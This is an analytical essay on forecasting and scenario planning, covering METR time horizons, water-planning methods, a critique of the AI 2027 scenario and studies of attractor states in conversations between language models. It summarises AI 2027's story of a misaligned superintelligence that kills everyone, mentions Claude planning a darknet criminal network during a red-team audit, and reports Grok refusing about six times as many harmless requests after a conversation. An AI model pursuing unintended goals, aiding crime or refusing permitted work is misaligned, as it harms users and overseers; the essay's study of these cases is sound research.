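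It is hard to choose between the rows using newer measurements. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June it said its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. Once a model completes nearly all of METR's tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a few failures, so it is hard to tell a true horizon of 30 hours from one of 300.

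## Scenarios and decisions in partly controllable systems

Several trend lines fit METR's record, and they imply very different futures within two years. When the evidence supports such different futures, planners often write several *scenarios* instead of one forecast. A scenario is a coherent description of one way events could unfold, and its writer may not assign it a probability.

Scenarios and forecasts need different tests. If a forecaster often gives rain a 70% chance, anyone can check whether it rains on about 70% of those days. A planner who writes a scenario in which the river floods in March claims only that a flood could happen, so a dry March doesn't prove the planner wrong. Scenarios can contradict one another and all be useful. In a partly controllable system, planners have another reason to write them, because to make a single forecast they would have to predict their own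 decisions.

### From nuclear war to the oil crisis

In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, wrote scenarios about how a nuclear war might begin and what could follow. Two nuclear powers had never fought one, so he had no base rate or trend to work from. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, reports that Kahn thought it most important to "think about the problem" and saw formal techniques as an obstacle to intuition.

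Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, brought scenarios into business. He tried to separate what was still uncertain from what earlier events had settled. In his example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can predict floods in one town after another downstream over the following days. In the early 1970s Wack thought something similar was true of oil. Importing countries wanted more oil every year, while some exporters already earned more than they could spend and had little reason to pump faster. His team therefore wrote scenarios in which supply was suddenly disrupted, and Shell's managers had considered one before exporters cut production and raised prices in late 1973.

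Weimer-Jehle counts the Shell scenarios among the first great successes of the intuitive approach. But much of the story comes from Wack's own 1985 articles. A single success is also weak evidence for a method, especially since companies whose scenarios missed the crisis had less reason to write about them.

### Crossing two uncertainties

The two-axis method, the best-known way to build scenarios, grew out of this tradition. We can illustrate it with an invented town that has to secure its water supply.

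1. The planners state the decision and the time horizon. The town must choose a plan for the next 20 years.
2. They list the forces that could affect the result, such as rainfall, population, jobs, energy prices and national water law.
3. They set aside whatever is almost certain. The town's oldest pipes will need replacing whatever else happens, so this goes into every scenario.
4. They rank the remaining forces by importance and uncertainty, and choose the two that score highest on both. Here these are rainfall and population.
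5. They cross the two forces to get four combinations, and write a story about how the town could arrive at each.
6. They test every plan in all four stories. They also choose early signs, such as the reservoir's level each September, that would suggest which story is coming true.

| | Population grows | Population shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall holds | Demand rises, but the reservoirs cope | Too few customers remain to pay for the pipes |
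| Rainfall falls | The town has to ration water | Less water serves fewer people |

This grid makes it easy to spot a plan that works in only one corner, but it leaves out a lot. If ten forces matter and each can go one of two ways, there are 1,024 combinations. Each corner contains 256 of them, and its story describes only one. If energy prices turn out to matter more than rainfall, all four stories could be misleading in the same way.

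Crossing the axes also assumes that every combination is possible. If falling rainfall ruins the local farms and people leave, the town may never have to ration water for a growing population. The grid gives no reason to treat its corners as equally likely, and doing so would be another use of the principle of indifference.

### Checking which futures hold together

Weimer-Jehle thinks intuition can't handle many interacting factors. Ten factors have 90 possible influences on one another, and in practice about half of these matter. If each factor can develop in three ways, there are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, combinations. He cites the psychologist George Miller, who concluded in 1956 that people can reliably keep track of about seven interacting elements, though later research suggests the number is lower.

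His alternative, *cross-impact balance analysis*, dates from 2001, and he published it in 2006. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart institute where he developed the method, recommends such techniques for topics that are too complex to work through mentally and understood only qualitatively. Analysts choose a few factors and list the possible states of each. Experts then judge how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other factors, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. A computer checks every combination of states and keeps those in which each factor is in the state best supported by the states of the others.

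The judgements in the following matrix are invented for illustration. Each row shows how one state affects the states in the columns.

| If this is the case | Jobs plentiful | Jobs scarce | Population growing | Population shrinking | Water reliable | Water unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs plentiful | | | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Jobs scarce | | | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Population growing | +2 | −2 | | | −1 | +1 |
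| Population shrinking | −2 | +2 | | | +1 | −1 |
| Water reliable | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | | |
| Water unreliable | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | | |

For example, plentiful jobs attract people and bring in taxes that pay for better waterworks, while a growing population slightly strains the water supply.

To test the combination of plentiful jobs, a growing population and reliable water, we add the three rows for those states. Plentiful jobs get a total of 2 + 1 = 3, and scarce jobs get −3. A growing population gets 3, and a shrinking one gets −3. Reliable water gets 2 − 1 = 1, and unreliable water gets −1. The combination is consistent because each of its states has the higher total for its factor.

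If we change the water to unreliable and keep the rest, the totals for water stay the same, because they depend only on jobs and population. Reliable water still has the higher total, so this combination fails. Only two of the eight combinations pass. One is the thriving town we began with, and the other is a declining town with scarce jobs, a shrinking population and unreliable water.

#### Consistent scenarios as fixed points

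We can turn the test into a rule of change, in which each factor moves to whichever of its states has the most support. A consistent combination is then a fixed point, because every factor is already in its best-supported state. If a thriving town's water supply breaks down for a while, the rule restores it, so the combination is also an attractor in the sense used for the marble in its dip. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the method as a way to identify possible stable futures.

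But the matrix doesn't determine which of the two futures the town will reach. Suppose jobs are scarce while the population is growing and the water is reliable. Together, the other two factors work against each of these states. If employers respond first, jobs become plentiful and the town thrives. If residents respond first, they start to leave, the waterworks lose their funding and the town declines. If all three factors change together at every step, the town alternates forever between this combination and its exact opposite. The experts judged how strong each influence is but not how fast it acts, so a forecaster would need more information to predict the endpoint.

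#### How one judgement changes the result

The scenarios also depend on the accuracy of the judgements. Suppose a hydrologist persuades the group that population growth strains the water supply strongly, so the four entries of size 1 for the effect of population on water become entries of size 3. In the thriving town, reliable water now scores 2 − 3 = −1, and unreliable water scores higher. The two consistent scenarios are now a thriving town with unreliable water and a declining town with reliable water, so changing one judgement has reversed the answer to the planners' question about water.

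Weimer-Jehle acknowledges that the method studies people's mental models of reality, not reality itself. He defends it partly with Vanessa Schweizer's comparison to predictions about psychological patients and offenders, where the evidence favours combining case data by a fixed formula over discussing each case. The comparison gives only limited support, because psychologists can check thousands of such predictions against results, whereas scenario writers may wait decades to check a few.

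The method can still reveal gaps in a set of scenarios chosen by intuition. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) applied it to the forty emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in 2000. They found that the four main storylines behind them differed widely in internal consistency, and that the set contained too few futures with very carbon-intensive development.

### Choosing a plan without choosing a future

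Even with a perfect list of consistent futures, the town wouldn't know what to build. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes addressed this problem in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (RAND, 2003). In their approach, *robust decision making*, planners start with some candidate plans, simulate each in hundreds or thousands of futures, and look for the conditions under which it fails. Then they improve the plans and repeat the simulations. They don't begin by agreeing on the most likely future and finding the best plan for it.

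They compare plans by *regret*, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. Suppose the town could either build a large reservoir now, or repair leaking pipes now and build a smaller reservoir only if water levels fall below an agreed mark. The invented costs below are in millions and include the cost of any shortages.

| Future | Cost of the reservoir | Cost of repairs first | Regret for the reservoir | Regret for repairs first |
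|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall holds | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Rainfall falls slowly | 110 | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Rainfall falls quickly | 130 | 170 | 0 | 40 |

The largest regret is 60 for the reservoir and 40 for repairs, so a council that wants to minimize its largest regret would choose repairs first.

According to the table, repairs are cheaper on average if the chance of a quick fall in rainfall is below one third, no matter how the remaining probability is divided between the other two futures. If the chance is above 60%, the reservoir is cheaper on average. Two experts who put the chance at 5% and 25% can therefore both recommend repairs without settling their disagreement.

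When plans are ranked by their largest regret, though, adding a plan that the council would reject can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes a desalination plant that would cost 200 million if rainfall holds and 190 million if it falls slowly, but only 90 million if it falls quickly, because the town could then sell water to its neighbours. The largest regret for repairs rises from 40 to 80 million, because the plant would be cheaper if rainfall fell quickly. The reservoir's stays at 60 million, and the plant's is 160 million. The council would now switch from repairs to the reservoir, although it has learned nothing about rainfall and wouldn't build the plant. The choice also depends on which futures the planners include. Lempert and colleagues therefore look at how a plan's regret varies over a wide range of futures instead of relying on its largest regret alone.

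#### Finding where a plan fails

Simulating many futures can also produce scenarios. Suppose the council tests the repair plan in 1,000 simulated futures, and the plan exceeds the budget in 180. A computer search finds that 150 of these failures are among the 200 futures in which rainfall drops by more than 20% and the population grows by more than 10%. These two conditions together cover 83% of the failures, and the plan fails in 75% of the futures that meet both. It fails in less than 4% of the other 800. The council now has a "much drier and more crowded" scenario worth discussing, and it knows to watch rainfall and population.

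RAND researchers did this with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. They found that the agency's existing plan was most likely to fail if three things happened together: rainfall declined, climate change reduced the supply of water from other regions, and less rain seeped into the groundwater.

The repair plan's 180 failures are 18% of the runs. That share depends on which futures the analysts chose to simulate, just as basin stability depends on the range of starting states, so it isn't the probability that the plan will fail. Every run also uses the same model. If that model leaves out something important, such as a contaminated aquifer, running it thousands of times won't correct the omission.

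Plans that can change course later tend to do well in these comparisons. The council doesn't have to predict the next 20 years of rainfall if it can monitor rainfall and respond in time. This advantage disappears if the response takes too long. For example, a reservoir that takes ten years to build would be little help if a drought began in three years.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

A good story may make people better prepared, but it can also distort their sense of how likely its events are. Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 how often people violate this rule, an error they called the *conjunction fallacy*.

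In a well-known experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% judged "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable, because everyone who fits it also fits the second.

Another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman is closer to scenario planning. In 1982 they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events,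 so adding a plausible cause more than tripled the estimate.

Some of the error comes from how the question is worded. In a problem about a health survey, 65% of people broke the conjunction rule when Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages, but only about 25% did when they asked how many out of 100 men fitted each description. Critics have also argued that people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That would explain the analysts' answers less well, because each analyst saw only one version of the question.

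The analysts' answers don't show which estimate was wrong. Mentioning the invasion may have made the suspension seem more likely than it was. Or it may have corrected an estimate that was too low, by reminding people of a real path to suspension that the first group had overlooked. A scenario can have both effects, and a reader can't easily tell them apart.

A scenario becomes less likely with each uncertain step added to it. If a story has 15 steps and each has a 90% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of only about 21%. Because each step seems likely, a reader may not notice how unlikely the whole story is.

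#### When experts write the scenarios

Philip Tetlock tested whether scenario exercises improve experts' judgement. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports asking experts to work through different futures for Canada and Japan and estimate their probabilities. As the experts considered each set of possibilities in more detail, they judged the individual possibilities more likely. Their estimates for mutually exclusive futures should have added up to 1, but after the exercises the totals were well above that. For example, raising the probability of each of six such futures from 1/6 to 1/4 brings the total to 1.5.

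Tetlock had found that experts who drew on many ideas forecast better than those who relied on one big idea. But scenarios inflated the probabilities given by these more open-minded experts the most. They could imagine how almost any story might come true, and they didn't lower the probabilities of the other stories to compensate. People who use scenarios can guard against this by writing down probabilities for a complete set of outcomes and checking that they add up to 100%.

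#### Evidence that scenarios help people prepare

Defenders of scenarios reply that scenarios are meant to help people prepare, so a distorted probability may do little harm if it leads to a better plan. A fire drill is useful even if it makes people overestimate the risk of fire. The overestimate could still do harm if it led a town to spend so much on drills that it neglected its hospital.

A few controlled studies have looked at how scenario planning affects decisions. Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that business students who had used scenario planning were less influenced by whether a choice was described in terms of gains or losses. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments with experts who assessed long-range investments in transport. After considering an investment in a scenario, the experts tended to change their opinion of it in the direction the scenario favoured. Considering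 several scenarios made them more likely to prefer flexible investments but did not reliably reduce their confidence.

These results support the claim that scenarios change what people choose, and robust decision making would often lead to flexible plans too. But the experiments measured judgements made soon after the exercise, not how the investments turned out over decades. And if one scenario can shift an expert's opinion, whoever selects the scenario has a lot of influence over the decision.

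### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most widely discussed scenario about AI, has had some of each effect. Published on 3 April 2025, it predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had, and describes month by month how this could happen. An imaginary company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By mid-2027, its agents are doing most of that research and making progress ten times as fast. This leads to a superhuman AI researcher and, by the end of the year, to a superintelligence whose goals its developers did not intend.

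The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether an oversight committee votes to slow down. If it votes to continue, AI eventually kills everyone. If it votes to slow down, the developers regain control, and people go on to settle the solar system. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the first ending as human extinction and the second as an irreversible concentration of power.

*AI 2027* is partly a scenario and partly a forecast. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He accepts that vague claims are more likely to be true, but thinks specific hypotheses are worth working out, even unlikely ones. The scenario's timing was similar to Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing, but Lifland expected things to take longer. His median for a "superhuman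 coder", which the scenario reaches in March 2027, was 2030.

#### How its authors graded it

The scenario contained enough numbers for its writers, who work at the AI Futures Project, to check its predictions. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that, overall, measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They also thought that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

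| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The figure of 65% depends on how the results are combined. It is an average across categories, chosen so that computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15 individual predictions, wouldn't dominate. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress on METR's time horizons was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the forecasting model, but 66% as fast as in the graph originally shared, which contained an error.

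The scenario's prediction of how much AI would speed up AI companies' own software research scored very low, at 17%. One of the authors explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers at the beginning of 2025, and now thought it was less than they originally believed.

The authors used the overall pace to adjust the scenario's later dates. In the scenario, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At the median of 84%, it would begin in spring 2027. The authors expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, so they moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

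In August 2026 AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that reality was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, using 75% as a working figure. At that speed, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027. The estimate isn't clear evidence that progress had accelerated since the first grading, because the group had also dropped some old predictions, including mid-2025 benchmark scores on which progress had been slow. In the scenario's account of mid-2026, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes acquiring computing power. This did not seem to have happened, so the group counted it as a miss. The largest numerical error was in how important the public considers AI.

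The authors graded their own work, but they published their estimates in a spreadsheet so that others could check them. They also described several ways their choices affected the result.

#### Criticism of the detail and the endings

In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, says she found the scenario's smooth narrative hard to evaluate because she couldn't tell which details its authors would stand behind or which research supported those details. The authors' research includes a graph with a trend line and a warning that the uncertainty is very large. Huang asks why they would focus readers on one line if many others would fit.

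She also objects that the endings reduce the future to extreme binaries. Two people's votes on a committee, which could split 6 to 4 or 4 to 6, decide between extinction and a flourishing civilisation. In the terms used for attractors, the story places the world almost exactly on the boundary between two basins and mentions no others. A reader could easily conclude that no other outcomes are possible, although the authors chose two endings for a story and did not map the possibilities.

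Huang's third objection is that a prediction can influence what it describes. People who believe a race is inevitable may join it, and she thinks the scenario should have pointed out where people could intervene. By her account, Kokotajlo replied that he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but recommendations would make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default. The recommendations came in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Rodriguez and Cox, in its story the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

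The numerical predictions partly answer the first objection, since a vague story can't be wrong about a benchmark score by ten percentage points. But Huang's interviewer expected that if a specific event failed to happen, the authors would say the general trend was still right. Their method allows this. They first judge whether events are roughly following the scenario, and if so, they estimate the speed and adjust the dates. An estimated speed of 65% then changes the date when the scenario ends, but it can't be used to tell whether events are heading somewhere else. That depends on the earlier judgement, which has no numerical test.

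#### Early steps and the endpoint

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, his co-author Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo got nearly everything right. His errors included predicting that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, when it did so in late 2022, and expecting AI to beat humans at the game Diplomacy about three years later than it did. This record is good evidence that he can foresee several years of progress in AI. But he published the scenario without finishing the story, so it gives little evidence of whether he can predict an endpoint.

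Success on the early steps supports the endpoint only if people who expect a different endpoint would have predicted different early steps. Suppose someone gives *AI 2027*'s account of a rapid rise to superintelligence a 20% chance. They then see growing revenue and better coding agents, which they think had a 90% chance of appearing if the account is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. The probability that it is right becomes

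0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27.

The increase is small because most of the alternatives also included better coding agents. If better coding agents had been equally likely in every scenario, the probability would have stayed at 20%.

People with similar short-term expectations sometimes expect different endpoints. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone may expect human-level AI to take longer without expecting slower progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks reveal less about progress towards it. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize, and a year of good benchmark scores wouldn't settle it.

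The two endings also depend on the superintelligence's goals, which the grading hardly covers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended, the way they can grade a benchmark score. The paper does check some related descriptions, such as that companies were training models to follow a written specification, but this was already true when the scenario came out.

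A better test would concern something on which the scenario and its rivals disagree. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which argues that the scenario is far off, predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027 and that nothing particularly scary will have happened. If AI is by then doing most AI research and speeding it up tenfold, the first prediction will have been wrong and *AI 2027* will have passed a hard test. Even then, the result would not show whether the system has the goals its developers intended, or whether only two outcomes remain possible for the world.

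## Where conversations between language models end up

Researchers can rerun a conversation between two language models as many times as they like and count how often it reaches each ending, which nobody can do with the world. Several groups have done this and report that the conversations settle into attractors, which are states that a system approaches from a range of starting points and returns to after small disturbances. Researchers understand little about how the models produce their replies, so these conversations are a good test of whether attractor analysis can predict an endpoint without that understanding.

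A language model takes the whole preceding conversation as its input, as Shanahan and Singler (2024) explain in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*. The program that runs the model picks each next word at random according to the model's probabilities. The state of the conversation is therefore its transcript, along with any instructions. Since the transcript only grows, a conversation can never return exactly to an earlier state, so any claim about an attractor has to use a coarser description of the state, such as the subject or style of the latest messages.

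### Two copies of Claude

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for its model Claude Opus 4. In one test, two copies of the model talked to each other with an open-ended instruction and no human user. Anthropic's researchers analysed the words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in a spiritual or poetic style. Within 30 turns, most conversations had moved to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or almost empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average. A spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of them, but one transcript contained it 2,725 times. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor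 and reported that it had emerged without intentional training.

Ko and Geiping (2026) write in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that more than 90% of the conversations went through every stage to the end. Anthropic gives that figure only for the share of conversations that discussed consciousness, and gives no exact figure for the share that reached the final stage.

The result also depended on whether the copies could end the conversation. When Anthropic let them do so at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual stage. A forecaster who knew only the 30-turn result would have predicted the wrong ending for these conversations.

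Anthropic also saw the spiritual state in automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these interactions reached it within 50 turns. The state can follow a very different start. In one test, an auditor program was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and Claude planned a criminal network on the darknet in its early messages, but its late messages were short lines of Buddhist vocabulary.

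Newer Claude models differ from one another. *Section 5*, a set of notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports less spiritual behaviour in that model than in Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That finding comes from an automated audit, so it doesn't show how two copies of Mythos Preview would end a free conversation. Ko and Geiping saw a pattern like the original one in Claude Opus 4.5. In one debate between two copies, the messages shrank to phrases such as "Stillness shared" and "Here."

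### How a small habit could take over

Ko and Geiping describe a possible explanation, which they credit to Scott Alexander. Each copy of the model tends to answer a friendly or thoughtful message with a slightly more intense one, so a small bias grows from turn to turn.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose gratitude and wonder make up 2% of the first message, and each reply multiplies their odds (their share divided by the share of everything else) by 1.1. Their share rises to 7% after 14 messages, 26% after 30 and 86% after 60. If each reply multiplies the odds by 0.95 instead, the share shrinks towards zero. A slight difference in how a model replies would then decide the endpoint, and someone who stopped reading after 14 messages might not notice the share growing.

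This fits the conversations that ended early without a spiritual stage. But the explanation alone doesn't predict which habit will grow. Before the experiment, someone could have used it to forecast that the copies would end up only telling jokes.

Ko and Geiping's own experiments give mixed support to the idea of amplification. They used another model to score the messages in debates between models. From the first turns to the last, agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1. Flattery, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.35 to 0.53 in GPT-4o mini's messages but fell from 0.35 to 0.17 in Claude Haiku 4.5's. The models' opinions on the topics didn't steadily become more extreme either. So if amplification is at work, it affects only some habits in some models.

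Repetition can also create a pattern without a partner. Ko and Geiping report that when Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models paraphrase a text and then repeatedly paraphrase the result, the text ended up alternating between two versions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way next-word prediction reinforces itself. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that single models ended up describing experiences when prompted to keep attending to their own processing. However, that prompt had already directed them towards the subject, while Anthropic's copies reached it from an open-ended start.

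### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping also examined whether other models have characteristic endpoints, and what happens when two different models talk. They chose 20 topics, including zoos, free college and the death penalty. In the main experiment, two participants debated a proposal for 20 turns, one with instructions to support it and the other to oppose it. Some debates were between two copies of the same model (self-play), and others were between different models.

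To compare the endpoints, the researchers used a program that converts each message into a list of 384 numbers, called an *embedding*. Messages with similar content and style get similar lists. The researchers then subtracted each topic's average embedding so that they could compare debates about zoos with debates about taxes. Each final message is then a point in 384-dimensional space.

Their measure of whether two models end up closer together is *contraction*:

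C = 1 − (distance between endpoints when the models debate each other) / (distance between their self-play endpoints).

C is 100% if the two models end in the same place and 0% if they end as far apart as their self-play endpoints. It averaged 23.6% over 17 pairings, ranging from −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash to 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The 95% interval included zero in four pairings.

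The average contraction depends on whether the researchers measure distances before or after averaging over topics. It was 44.0% when Ko and Geiping first averaged each model's endpoints over all topics and then measured the distances. This hides differences within individual topics, so they rely on the lower figure, which comes from measuring the distances first.

They then measured how far each model moved. For example, model A's self-play endpoint might be at (0, 0) on a map and model B's at (10, 0). If A ends at (3, 8) when it debates B, it has moved three tenths of the way towards B's self-play endpoint, so its *pull* is 0.3. It has also moved sideways by 0.8 of the distance between the two self-play endpoints.

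The average pull was lowest for Claude Haiku, at 0.266, and highest for GPT-4.1 nano, at 0.665. GPT-4.1 nano debated only one partner, GPT-4o mini, so its figure isn't strong evidence that it yields to partners in general. All five of Haiku's partners moved further towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards them, though for Qwen 3.5 the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The pull matched changes in what the models wrote. Haiku's messages often comment on the conversation itself. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku began to write questions about whether the two sides had really tested their agreement, and Gemini Flash Lite's replies soon turned to the same theme. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up exchanging compliments with little further argument.

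Some of the measured pull could arise even if the partner had no influence. A single self-play endpoint is partly random, and further runs on the same topic would scatter around the model's usual endpoint. The direction from that single endpoint back to the usual one is often partly towards the partner. Ko and Geiping report no baseline for this effect. Contraction is less affected by it, because two models that ignored each other would end about as far apart as their self-play endpoints.

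Sideways movement averaged 0.82 of the distance between the two self-play endpoints. As a baseline, the researchers replaced A's endpoint with one from its self-play debates on other topics, and the average was still 0.75. Ordinary variation between topics is therefore large enough to account for most of the apparent sideways movement.

### Does each model have its own region?

If each model has its own attractor, its endpoints should be distinguishable from those of other models. Ko and Geiping's main evidence for this is a separation score. The score for model A is the average squared distance between its self-play endpoints and those of the nearest other model, B, divided by A's spread W_A, which is the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their centre. All eight models score above 1, and the researchers conclude that each model's region is separate from that of the model nearest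 to it.

But this score is never below 1, wherever the endpoints are. Ko and Geiping don't give the calculation, but anyone can check it by expanding the squares. If D is the distance between the centres of the two sets, the average squared distance between their members is W_A + W_B + D². The score is therefore

1 + W_B/W_A + D²/W_A.

Suppose two models each have endpoints at 0 and 2 on a line, so each set of endpoints has a spread of 1. The squared distances between members of the two sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. The score is therefore 2, even though the sets are identical. Four of the eight real models score below 2.

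An appendix to the paper gives a second score, which measures the rival's endpoints from A's centre. For every model it equals the first score minus 1, so it still includes the rival's spread. Subtracting that spread too leaves D²/W_A, which depends on the rival only through its centre. The third column below gives this value, calculated from the figures in the appendix. The last column compares the distance between debates on different topics at the end with the distance at the start.

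| Model | Ko and Geiping's separation score | D²/W_A | Spread across topics, last turn divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 1.09 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.07 | 1.49 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus (10 turns) | 1.84 | 0.71 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.32 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.31 | 1.51 |

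For six of the eight models, the squared distance to the rival's centre is smaller than the model's own spread. Another measure in the appendix, the variance between the models' centres divided by each model's own spread, is below 1 for five of the eight. The paper's two-dimensional maps show much clearer separation, but they keep only the two directions in which self-play messages vary most.

These figures don't prove that the regions are the same. In 384 dimensions, a model's spread adds up over many directions, while the difference between two centres lies along only one. If Nemotron's spread were divided evenly among all the directions, even its low value of 0.31 would put the two centres about 11 standard deviations apart. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so the separation is probably less clear than that.

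Ko and Geiping also calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to others. Grouping the endpoints on the two-dimensional map by model gave 0.07, and grouping them by topic gave −0.03. A score of 0.07 is low, but random relabelling would rarely produce one as high. The model therefore affects where a debate ends, but the evidence for neatly separated regions is much weaker than the separation score suggests.

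The last column shows that for five of the eight models, debates on different topics were further apart at the end than at the start. Some spreading was likely because the debates opened with similarly worded messages. But conversations that approach a common endpoint should eventually draw together, and only three models' debates had done so by the last turn.

### Which models reach the spiritual state?

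*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) returned to free conversation. The researchers ran five conversations for each of seven models. In each, two copies of the model exchanged 60 messages, 30 each, starting with "Hello!". Their instructions gave them complete freedom to explore any topic.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual state within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. So the state is not unique to Claude, and not all Claude models reach it.

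These results depend on how Lopez-Sola and colleagues classified the conversations. They used six phases from a group called Recursive Labs and counted the last two as spiritual bliss. The phases run from ordinary exchanges through philosophy and gratitude to spiritual language and finally to symbols or near-silence. *Mapping Claude's Spiritual Bliss Attractor*, an unreviewed preprint, also reports six phases, based on 1,500 conversations.

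Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models in the study, judged which phase each conversation had reached. Its instructions described the spiritual attractor as a documented pattern that conversations between AI systems tend to converge towards, which could have made it more likely to find the pattern. Because long farewells can look like the final phase, the researchers accepted that label only if the conversation had already spent some time in phase 4 or later.

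Sorting conversations into the six phases can also obscure other endpoints. In one conversation, two copies of Grok 4.3 kept writing about a lawsuit over a flood, and message after message began with the same words. The judge assigned it to phase 1, "initialization", because none of the phases fits a repetitive legal drama. Someone who checked only whether the conversation had become spiritual would conclude that it had not settled, although it seems to have settled into a different pattern.

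Lopez-Sola and colleagues also plotted how fast each conversation moved between phases. The four models that reached the spiritual phases slowed down there, which the researchers consider consistent with a stable endpoint. But phase 6 is the top of the scale, so a conversation that reaches it can't advance further. The better evidence for a stable endpoint is that these conversations did not fall back to earlier phases.

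#### Safer answers afterwards

The researchers then tested whether a finished conversation changes how a model handles harmful requests. They placed the transcript in the model's input, followed by one of 300 harmful requests. The share of safe answers increased markedly for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, modestly for Grok and barely for GPT-4.1 nano. The Claude models already answered almost all of the requests safely.

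A model can also appear safer by refusing everything, so the researchers tested the models on 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Gemini and DeepSeek refused no more of these after a conversation than before, but Grok refused about six times as many.

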